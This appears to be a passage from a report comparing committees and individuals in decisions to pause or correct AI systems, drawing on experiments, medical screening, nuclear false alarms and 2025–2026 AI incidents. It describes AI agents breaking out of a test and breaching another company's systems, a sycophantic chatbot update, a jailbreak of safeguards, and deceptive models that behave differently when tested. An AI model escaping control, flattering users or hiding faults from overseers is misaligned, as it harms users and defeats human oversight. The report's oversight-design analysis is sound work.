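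The voting rule made almost no difference, although it had a large effect in the calculations for separate voters. In the urn task, groups were right 89.2% of the time under majority rule and 89.5% when all five had to agree. In the interest-rate task, they scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always joined them immediately. A two-vote rule for stopping an AI might therefore make little difference after a discussion, though overseers who feared a catastrophe might be less willing to give way than these students were.

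### The Bank of England's version

In 1997 the British government moved the power to set interest rates from one politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to a committee at the Bank of England. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005), a study by three of the Bank's staff, used a similar game to test whether committees do better. The players were 170 economics students in 34 committees of five. Each member voted at a separate computer, and the median vote became the interest rate.

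Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41, while a near-ideal rule for setting rates scored 85. The individuals' average includes their first attempts, when many had no idea how the economy worked. In the last four rounds, which they again played alone, they averaged 51.

Taking the median vote protects a committee from one or two bad players, but this explains only part of the gain. Committees scored about 13 points more than their own median member did in the final solo rounds. Lombardelli and colleagues think members learned from seeing how the others voted. Discussion did not seem to help, since committees that could discuss their votes scored 67 and those that could not scored 69, a difference that could be due to chance.

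Committees scored slightly more than their best member had averaged alone (68 against 65), but the evidence for that difference is weak. Committees beat every member's score from the final rounds, when everyone had practised, except the best member's. An organisation that could reliably pick a committee's best member would have lost little by letting that person decide alone.

Committees outperformed individuals most clearly at avoiding disasters. Individuals often scored below zero, a few of them far below, but only one committee score was negative, at −1.8. This difference matters for decisions about AI, where one terrible error could outweigh many small ones.

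### Groups with a leader

*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) repeated the interest-rate experiment with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. Groups again scored higher than individuals (86.6 against 81.1) and again needed no more evidence before acting. Real committees usually have someone in charge, and in half of the sessions the student with the best solo score led the group. The leader reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points.

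| | No leader | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| Groups of eight | 87.1 | 88.4 |

Blinder and Morgan found that leaders made no measurable difference to group scores after accounting for members' ability. Group size also mattered little. Groups of eight scored about one point more than equally able groups of four, partly because the larger groups changed the interest rate less often.

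This experiment does not show that a group beats its best member, because the leaders never decided for the group by themselves. When playing alone, the leaders had outscored their groupmates by an average of 10.8 points, which implies solo scores of roughly 84 in the groups of four and 88 in the groups of eight. Those groups later scored about the same together. Some of the leaders' early success was probably luck, but their later solo scores suggest that much of it was skill.

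Blinder and Morgan warn against applying the result to every kind of committee. Their students all had the same goal, faced no crisis and had only 90 minutes to develop respect for a leader. Overseers of an AI may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and in that case a leader could matter more.

### Better reasoning and more selfish choices

Economists have also compared groups and individuals in games where one side's result depends on what another does. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, which usually means calculating well and looking after their own payoff.

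Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reach a similar conclusion from 25 years of research. They cite experiments in which groups were less overconfident, showed less hindsight bias and made fewer errors with probabilities. But a study of mutual funds found no significant difference in performance between team-run and individually run funds, and adding an irrelevant, inferior candidate to a hiring decision swayed groups more than individuals.

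Groups' selfishness is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Nearly all the experiments by Insko, Schopler and their colleagues found that groups betrayed each other more often than individuals did. Kugler and colleagues give three possible reasons. Members support each other in putting their own side first, they expect another group to be greedy, and they can hide behind a joint decision. Consistent with the third reason, groups were more competitive when a vote concealed what each member had wanted.

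An AI company that reasons better about its own interests could make worse decisions for everyone else. Suppose failing to stop a dangerous AI would do 50 units of harm, 10 of them to the company, and stopping a safe one would do the company 1 unit of harm. The company should stop the AI once the chance of danger exceeds about 2% if it counts all the harm, but should wait until the chance exceeds about 9% if it counts only its own. If the chance is 5%, a committee that estimates it correctly and serves the company faithfully will leave the AI running. A less calculating individual might stop it out of concern for the public.

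This is an extrapolation, because the experiments mostly set players against each other for small sums and involved no harm to the public. If it is right, making the committee more competent would not solve the problem. The company would need to bear more of the harm, or appoint committee members whose loyalty is to the people at risk. Recording each member's vote would also make it harder for members to avoid responsibility for the decision.

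### When groups amplify a bias

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 experiments that directly compared the systematic errors, or biases, of groups and individuals. The experiments covered 15 kinds of bias, seven of them in only one study each. Groups most often showed more bias than individuals, but in some experiments they showed less. Neither the type of bias nor the type of task explained the pattern.

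Kerr and colleagues argue that whether groups are more or less biased than individuals depends on how a group turns its members' first opinions into a decision. If the majority's opinion usually prevails, groups choose the more popular option even more often than individuals do. The effect of a bias then depends on how close the case is.

Suppose a polite tone in an AI's messages makes each overseer 15 percentage points less likely to vote to stop it, although the tone is irrelevant to the danger. In a close case, the chance that one overseer votes to stop the AI falls from 60% to 45%. The chance that a majority of five does so falls from 68% to 41%, so the group nearly doubles the bias. In a clearer case, where one overseer's chance falls from 20% to 5%, the majority's chance falls only from 6% to almost zero. The group reduces the bias here because the tone seldom changes which side has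 the majority.

Groups behave differently when one member can prove a point to the rest. Suppose each of five overseers has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw in an AI's safety tests. If they can only vote, a majority will find the flaw 6% of the time. If anyone who finds it can convince the others, the group will recognise it 67% of the time. A company therefore has good reason to give its overseers the logs and tools they need to demonstrate a problem.

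"Proof" here means whatever the group accepts as proof. Kerr and colleagues point out that Galileo's inquisitors were certain that everything revolved around the Earth, and evidence of Jupiter's moons did not persuade them otherwise. A company's staff might be just as certain of some belief about their own product, and a single member who appealed to it could turn a committee away from a correct decision.

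Biasing information can also change the discussion itself. Jurors in criminal trials are supposed to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, and evenly split mock juries acquit about four times as often as they convict. In one experiment, all the evenly split juries acquitted a physically attractive defendant, but only three of ten acquitted an unattractive one. With so few juries, the difference could be due to chance, but a rule such as "if in doubt, stop the AI" may similarly be weakest when something irrelevant makes the AI seem likeable.

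The way the choice is described may also matter. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) asked groups of three to choose between a sure result and a gamble with the same average payoff. In groups that began divided, the members who favoured the gamble prevailed in 3 of 13 cases when the researchers described the results as gains, but in 8 of 10 when they described them as losses. Shutting down a profitable AI is a certain loss, while leaving it running offers a chance of losing nothing. A committee that sees the decision this way may be inclined to leave the AI running.

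### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening allows a comparison between one professional and two, using real patients. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 studies that compared this with a single reading. Double reading found more cancers but also recalled more women for further tests, as theory predicts if either reader alone can order a recall.

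The results were better when the programme had a way to settle disagreements, such as a third reader. The odds of detecting a cancer still rose, by 2% to 15%, but the odds of a recall fell by 4% to 8%. This arrangement therefore did better than a single reader on both kinds of error. It resembles pausing an AI at a low threshold, then reviewing the decision before making any lasting correction.

Recent trials have replaced the second radiologist with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial (early results in Lång et al., 2023), the AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

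| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 40,024 | 39,996 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI-supported group, with little more than half the work. In another Swedish study, by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), two radiologists found 250 cancers among 55,581 women, while one radiologist and an AI found 261. The AI as sole first reader found 246. Radiologists discussed the suspicious mammograms before recalling anyone, so the AI did not decide alone even when it was the only first reader.

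A second reader therefore does not have to be human. But an AI that helps judge another AI may share that AI's training and faults, a problem that did not arise for the tumour-detection software in these trials.

### Committees that stop clinical trials

Stopping a clinical trial is the professional decision here that is most like stopping an AI. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, usually of doctors and statisticians independent of the company or agency paying for the trial. The committee sees the results for each treatment as they come in, while the researchers running the trial normally do not. It can recommend stopping if the treatment is harmful, is clearly beneficial or has no realistic chance of working, but the sponsor or steering committee usually makes the final decision.

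These committees work with stopping rules that the trial's planners fix in advance, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the committee counts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time as a real effect. The committee will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time if it checks once, and about 14% of the time if it makes five evenly spaced checks. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, the committee can typically stop the trial at an early check only for a difference that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time.

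Overseers who review the same AI repeatedly are more likely to stop it needlessly at least once. If any two of five steady overseers can stop an AI, they stop a safe one in 8% of reviews. Over ten reviews, each with new, independent evidence, they would stop it at least once 57% of the time. Requiring a majority would lower that to 8%. A threshold that suits a single review can therefore be too low for monthly reviews, unless a needless stop is brief and does little harm.

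Stopping a trial early can also exaggerate the treatment's apparent benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials on the same questions that had not stopped early. The relative risk in the early-stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the longer trials found that a treatment prevented 20% of heart attacks, the estimate from a typical early-stopped trial would be 43%. The exaggeration was greatest in small trials, and formal stopping rules did not reduce it.

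Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit because they are most likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look unusually good. A company that tested a new model repeatedly and released it the first time the results looked safe enough would overestimate its safety for the same reason. Someone who stopped an AI at its worst test result would likewise overestimate the danger, though this is usually the less harmful mistake.

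Bassler and colleagues compared early-stopped trials with longer ones, not committees with individuals, so their results cannot show whether one experienced statistician with the same data and the same rule would have stopped the wrong trials more often than a committee. Committees are widely used, which shows that the medical profession trusts them, but people may value their independence and legitimacy as much as their accuracy.

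### How closely do these tasks resemble a correction decision?

| Task | When deciders learn if they were right | How often they face it | Could the thing they judge deceive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn and interest-rate games | Within the session | Dozens of times in an hour or two | No |
| Reading mammograms | Months or years later | Thousands of times a year | No |
| Monitoring a clinical trial | After later trials, if ever | A few times per trial | No |
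| Correcting a powerful AI | Perhaps never | Rarely | Yes |

Groups outperform individuals most clearly in the games, which are the least like a correction decision. Students played many rounds and could see how they were doing. In the Bank of England experiment, much of the committees' advantage came from members learning from each other's votes over many periods. Overseers who meet once to decide about a new AI would have less chance to learn this way.

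The games also differ from AI oversight in how often there is a problem to detect. Students knew that the urn's colours would change in every round, so they only had to work out when and in which direction. Overseers must first decide whether anything is wrong, and usually nothing is. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* (2002) reports experiments closer to this situation, with extreme probabilities and clues that varied in how informative they were. Under some of these conditions, people became less accurate as they received more information. Majority voting combined their judgments well on some problems but did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

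Mammogram screening is a better model of rare danger. In the standard arm of the MASAI trial, screening found cancer in about one woman in 200, and three quarters of the women recalled did not have cancer. Double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, still helps under these conditions. But the comparison with AI is limited because a deceptive AI, unlike a tumour, might behave differently during a test.

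Companies could run a more relevant experiment by training some models to misbehave in known ways and mixing them with safe ones. They could then give the same evidence to individuals and to committees without saying how many models were dangerous. The dangerous models could be rare, and some could be trained to hide their faults. Because the experimenters would know which models were dangerous, they could measure both misses and false alarms on the task overseers face, which is judging AI models. The experiment could not reproduce the pressure of stopping a product that millions of people use.

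## Are committees too slow for an emergency?

A majority of five independent overseers misses 5.8% of dangerous systems, compared with 20% for one overseer, but these figures don't include the effect of the time a committee takes to decide. The AI may keep doing harm while the members contact each other, read the evidence and talk. Blinder and Morgan did not time their student groups, so their experiments cannot show how much harm an AI would do during that delay.

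### How long can a group take?

Suppose a dangerous AI does 1% of the total possible harm each minute, so the harm is complete after 100 minutes. A single overseer who decides immediately misses the danger in 20% of cases, and then all the harm happens. In the other 80% none does, so the average harm is 20% of the total. A committee that takes 15 minutes misses the danger in only 5.8% of cases, but 15% of the harm happens before it acts in the other 94.2%. The average harm is then 5.8% + 0.942 × 15%, or 19.9%, barely less than with the single overseer. If the committee takes 30 minutes, the average rises to 34%.

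The delay at which the two are equal is:

**break-even delay = (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>g</sub>) / (h × (1 − m<sub>g</sub>))**

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the individual's miss rate, *m*<sub>g</sub> is the group's, and *h* is the share of the total harm that happens each minute. The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows also count false alarms, assuming that 5% of systems are dangerous.

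| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes |
| Harm grows by 10% a minute | 90 seconds |
| Harm grows by 1% an hour | 15 hours |
| Members' errors are correlated (*ρ* = 0.5) | 6 minutes |
| Any two of the five can stop the AI | 19 minutes |
| A miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm | 19 minutes |
| A miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm | 52 minutes |

The group can take longer if false alarms do a lot of harm, because it stops far fewer safe systems than one overseer does. It has much less time if its members tend to make the same mistakes, because the gain in accuracy that justifies the delay is then smaller.

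Some of the other assumptions favour the individual. A person who has to decide immediately may judge worse than one who has an hour, and if haste raised the individual's miss rate to 30%, the committee could take nearly 26 minutes. Harm may also start slowly. If it doubled every 10 minutes and reached the total after 100 minutes, most of it would come at the end, and the committee could take about 73 minutes. But the calculation also treats a miss as final, although an overseer who wrongly leaves an AI running might check again ten minutes later and stop it. And if the harm is a single event, such as the AI copying itself to outside computers, a delay matters only if it pushes the decision past that event.

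A panel that votes without meeting may be faster than one person. Suppose all five members recognise the danger, and each replies after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. On average, the second vote arrives after 4.5 minutes, the third after 7.8 and the fifth after 22.8. A single overseer with the same distribution of delays takes 10 minutes on average, because nobody else can respond if that person is asleep or in another meeting. Requiring only a few votes therefore saves time as well as reducing misses, while requiring unanimity makes the group wait for its slowest member.

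### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, an automated trading system at the American broker Knight Capital ran out of control for about 45 minutes. Its trades in that time eventually cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied, in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

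A technician at Knight had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so that one still held old, defective code. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests, and turned 212 small orders into more than four million trades. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

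Senior staff at Knight saw the unusual positions building up as soon as trading began. Their monitoring software could not stop the orders, so a person had to decide to stop them. The technology team searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In the process they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the same defective code on those servers too. The firm had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

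The Knight case is good evidence about the harm delay can do, but not about committees. The trouble was that staff tried to work out what was wrong before anyone had decided whether the system should stay connected in the meantime, not that a vote was slow. One technician working alone could easily have done the same. A loss limit that disconnected the system automatically would have helped in either case, and Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

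People overseeing an AI could make the same mistake, because finding out why a model has misbehaved is interesting and may take days. They need to know much less to decide whether to pause it.

### Six minutes to judge a nuclear attack

During the Cold War, the United States expected a Soviet land-based missile to hit about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine's missile to hit sooner. It still relied on groups to judge whether an attack was real. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of telephone conference between command posts. Duty officers held the lowest, senior commanders joined the middle one, and the highest would have brought in the president.

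On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missiles. Officers called a conference at the middle level. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account that the conference correctly dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles.

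By then, some people had already acted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighter planes took off, and that the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him.

Six minutes is well under the 15 that the committee in the example has. But these officers had open telephone lines, assigned roles and constant practice. They held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 alone. A company that first had to work out whom to invite could not expect to be as fast.

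In NORAD's next serious false alarm, on June 3, 1980, one person acted faster than a group. A failing computer chip put 2s in place of zeros in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles. The duty controller at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers, told crews to board their planes and start the engines. According to a Pentagon account in the National Security Archive, this took less than two minutes, while the Pentagon's duty officer did not call a conference until at least 12 minutes after the first false display.

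The officers quickly agreed that the warning was false, because the sensors showed nothing and different command posts were seeing different numbers, but they were slower to act on that conclusion. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference anyway, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That conference triggered further precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

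One controller could start the engines because they were easy to stop again. Launching a nuclear attack would have taken many more steps by senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater called the controller's order prudent, but the military soon made such precautions harder to trigger. That June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings without confirmation, according to a record in the National Security Archive.

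This arrangement lets people make reversible decisions faster than irreversible ones. Nuclear cases are only a limited guide to AI, because the irreversible mistake in a nuclear alert is usually to act, so delay protects against it. When an AI is doing harm, a pause can usually be reversed, but delay may allow irreversible damage.

### Petrov and the submarine B-59

The best-known case of one person getting such a judgment right happened in the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

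Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The argument was sensible, but it would have made him miss a real attack if the United States had planned a small first strike. He was also not the only barrier to war, since several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans at the time did not call for launching missiles on a warning alone. The case shows that one well-informed officer can overrule a faulty machine under pressure, but nobody knows what a committee in his place would have concluded.

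On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a group supposedly prevented disaster on the Soviet submarine B-59. American ships had hunted the submarine until its batteries ran low, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, which the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted* repeats, the captain ordered the torpedo's launch, but the three most senior officers had to agree and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. If this version is accurate, a rule requiring unanimity prevented an irreversible act.

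The witnesses do not clearly support this version. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalls that the captain controlled his anger and surfaced after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, but he does not describe a vote.

The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different account, partly from the commander of another submarine, in which B-59 had already surfaced when an American plane fired near it. The captain thought war had begun and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the way down. Arkhipov saw the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News summarises a version by the historian Serhii Plokhy in which the captain got below and ordered the torpedo's preparation before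 Arkhipov shouted down to stop.

If the later accounts are right, the protection came from a colleague who had seen something the captain had not, and from a few seconds of accidental delay. These accounts support having a second person present in an emergency, but they provide little evidence about how many officers should have to agree.

### Why near misses give no error rates

Every warning described here was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking at them would have had a perfect record. The cases therefore cannot show how often people would have missed a real attack, or whether individuals or groups are reliable in a crisis.

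The cases are also few. American officers held four middle-level conferences in 1979 and 1980, and none led to a conference with the president. A group that was wrong half the time would get four decisions right in a row about 6% of the time. People remember these cases because they ended well, and if one of the decisions had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it.

Ordinary records would be more useful than famous stories because they include the uneventful cases. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America and never wrongly called the highest-level conference. If those cases were independent and alike, the rate of that error was probably below about 2%. This estimate applies only to false alarms in peacetime, and there is no comparable record of individuals who faced the same warnings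 alone.

The record of false warnings from computer faults is worse. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no count of them before June 1980, and its staff could say only that there might be two or three a year. Companies that run AI systems could avoid this gap by recording every alert, including those that staff dismiss within a minute.

### What happens while nobody has decided

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the AI keeps running while the committee deliberates. If the AI pauses instead, the harm doesn't grow during that time, but a slow decision keeps a safe AI out of use for longer.

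Suppose again that 5% of systems are dangerous, a miss loses 50 units and a needless shutdown loses 1. The committee takes 30 minutes to decide, and each minute of needless pause loses 0.01 units.

| Who decides | What the AI does in the meantime | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, immediately | Nothing, as there is no delay | 0.60 |
| Majority of five, after 30 minutes | Keeps running | 0.86 |
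| Majority of five, after 30 minutes | Stays paused | 0.44 |

Changing only the default action makes the committee do better than a single overseer instead of worse, with the same members and the same judgment. Most of the remaining loss comes from pausing safe systems. If a needless pause added more than about 0.016 units of loss per minute, the single overseer would do better again.

For the default to work, something has to trigger the pause before the committee meets. If that depends on one person on duty who misses 20% of dangers, the committee will never hear about those cases. Any of several people or an automatic monitor should therefore be able to start a pause. The pause also has to last until the committee decides. If it expires after an hour, the AI may be restarted while the committee is still arguing.

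### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after its AI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the rule and other measures, including a temporary pause in some training. Automated monitors check models' tool use during some kinds of training and testing. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they send a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

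The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the AI running, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. A group that still cannot agree after half an hour therefore stops the AI, which gives members who doubt the danger a reason to look for evidence quickly.

Thirty minutes would still be too long for the fastest harms. An AI that did 1% of the total harm each minute would do 30% before the deadline, more than the 20% average loss under one overseer who acts immediately. Teams that never missed a real danger but took the full half-hour would do better than that overseer only if the harm took more than two and a half hours to complete. The teams can pause the AI sooner when the danger is obvious.

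The Hugging Face breach developed much more slowly than that. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If so, a half-hour discussion would have made little difference, and the important delay was in noticing the problem. But that claim is about a known incident, and it doesn't show that the monitoring will catch the next one.

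The rule also depends on people to carry out the pause. If all three teams miss the alert, or each assumes that another is handling it, the activity continues even though the official default is to stop. Naming one person on each shift who must pause the activity at the deadline would reduce this risk while leaving the investigation to the group.

*OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. Whether that is better than a half-hour review depends largely on what share of alerts are real. Suppose a miss does 50 units of damage, a needless stop does 1, each minute of delay on a real alert does 0.5 (1% of a miss), and staff judge every alert correctly after 30 minutes. Automatic shutdown then does less damage if more than one alert in 16 is real. If staff would sometimes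 dismiss a real alert, the threshold is even lower.

Automatic monitors make mistakes, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns users that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI's monitor pauses the session, then lets the user decide whether to continue. This gives the user time to think, but it leaves the decision to one person who wants the work finished. For a powerful AI, a company could keep the automatic pause and have a committee decide whether to restart it. The committee could take as long as it needed while the system was off.

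## How have real decisions to stop or change AI systems been made?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and the US government changed or stopped several well-known AI systems and gave at least some of their reasons. Outsiders can usually work out what happened and when, but they seldom learn who made the decision. In the most important case, the two sides disagreed about whether the decision was right.

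### An unauthorised edit to Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone, whom xAI did not identify, had edited its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed the edit the same week.

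The company promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts for public comment and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

Nobody defends the edit, so it is a clear case of a change that made an AI worse. It is weaker evidence about honest mistakes, because someone who deliberately evades review has not simply misjudged.

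A review also protects an AI only if nobody can skip it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder had already blamed an employee for an unapproved edit in February 2025 that briefly made Grok suppress sources accusing Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI thus had three months' warning before the "white genocide" answers that one employee could change the prompt alone. In July 2025, after Grok also gave antisemitic answers, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the promised checks it had put in place.

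Requiring a second person's approval can do harm if the rule also covers repairs, because the chatbot will keep giving bad answers while staff look for a reviewer. A company could let any employee on duty restore the last approved prompt alone, and require a second person's approval only for new wording.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI made its mistake a few weeks earlier through its normal process. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company rolled the update back three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

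The evidence before the release was mixed. In its later account, OpenAI said its automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The favourable user trials persuaded OpenAI to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

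A larger trial would probably not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so the fault itself led users to rate the update highly. The expert testers had noticed something that did not show up in the other evidence, but they had only an impression and could not prove that anything was wrong.

OpenAI might have caught the problem if a few uneasy testers had been able to delay the release until someone looked into their doubts. Such a rule would also delay good updates, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Even a complete record would cover few updates, since ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received only five major ones (Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

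This is the best-documented error among these cases, because the company, its users and outside observers all agree that the update was bad. It is still poor evidence on whether groups or individuals make more errors, because OpenAI describes the choice as the company's and does not say whether one manager or a committee made it. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, which gives better evidence to whoever makes the decision.

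### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

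| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order |
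| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The warning reached the government partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy then mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

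Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may send abroad. His letter required government approval before any foreign national, including one living in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on very shaky legal ground because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI systems used over the internet.

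Officials presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

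The officials also regarded Mythos as more capable than anything else on the market, so a hole in its safeguards might expose more. If they were right, Anthropic was about to commit a miss, and a reversible stop was the cautious choice. Nolan mentions a report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company.

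Anthropic considered the order a false alarm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent legal process.

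The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, while a source at Anthropic said the 90-minute ultimatum was the first sign that the government saw a threat to national security.

### Was the order a false alarm?

Later tests support Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak revealed. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

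These tests do not settle whether the order was reasonable. Anthropic ran them and had a strong interest in the result, and the government has not published all its evidence. Officials also did not have the results on June 12. A jailbreak that produces only harmless work may still be a sign that a more dangerous one exists, and officials had to decide how much weight to give that possibility.

The end of the order does not settle the question either, because Anthropic changed the model first. Officials can say that the order worked, while Anthropic can still say that there was never much to fix. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the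 government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls.

One official signed the order after a series of conversations among company executives, White House staff and at least one other cabinet member, so the decision was neither one person's alone nor a committee vote. The published accounts do not show whether the five other companies that called had each tested the model or were passing on Amazon's finding. Their calls would have been valuable confirmation if each had run its own test, but added almost nothing if they were repeating Amazon's result.

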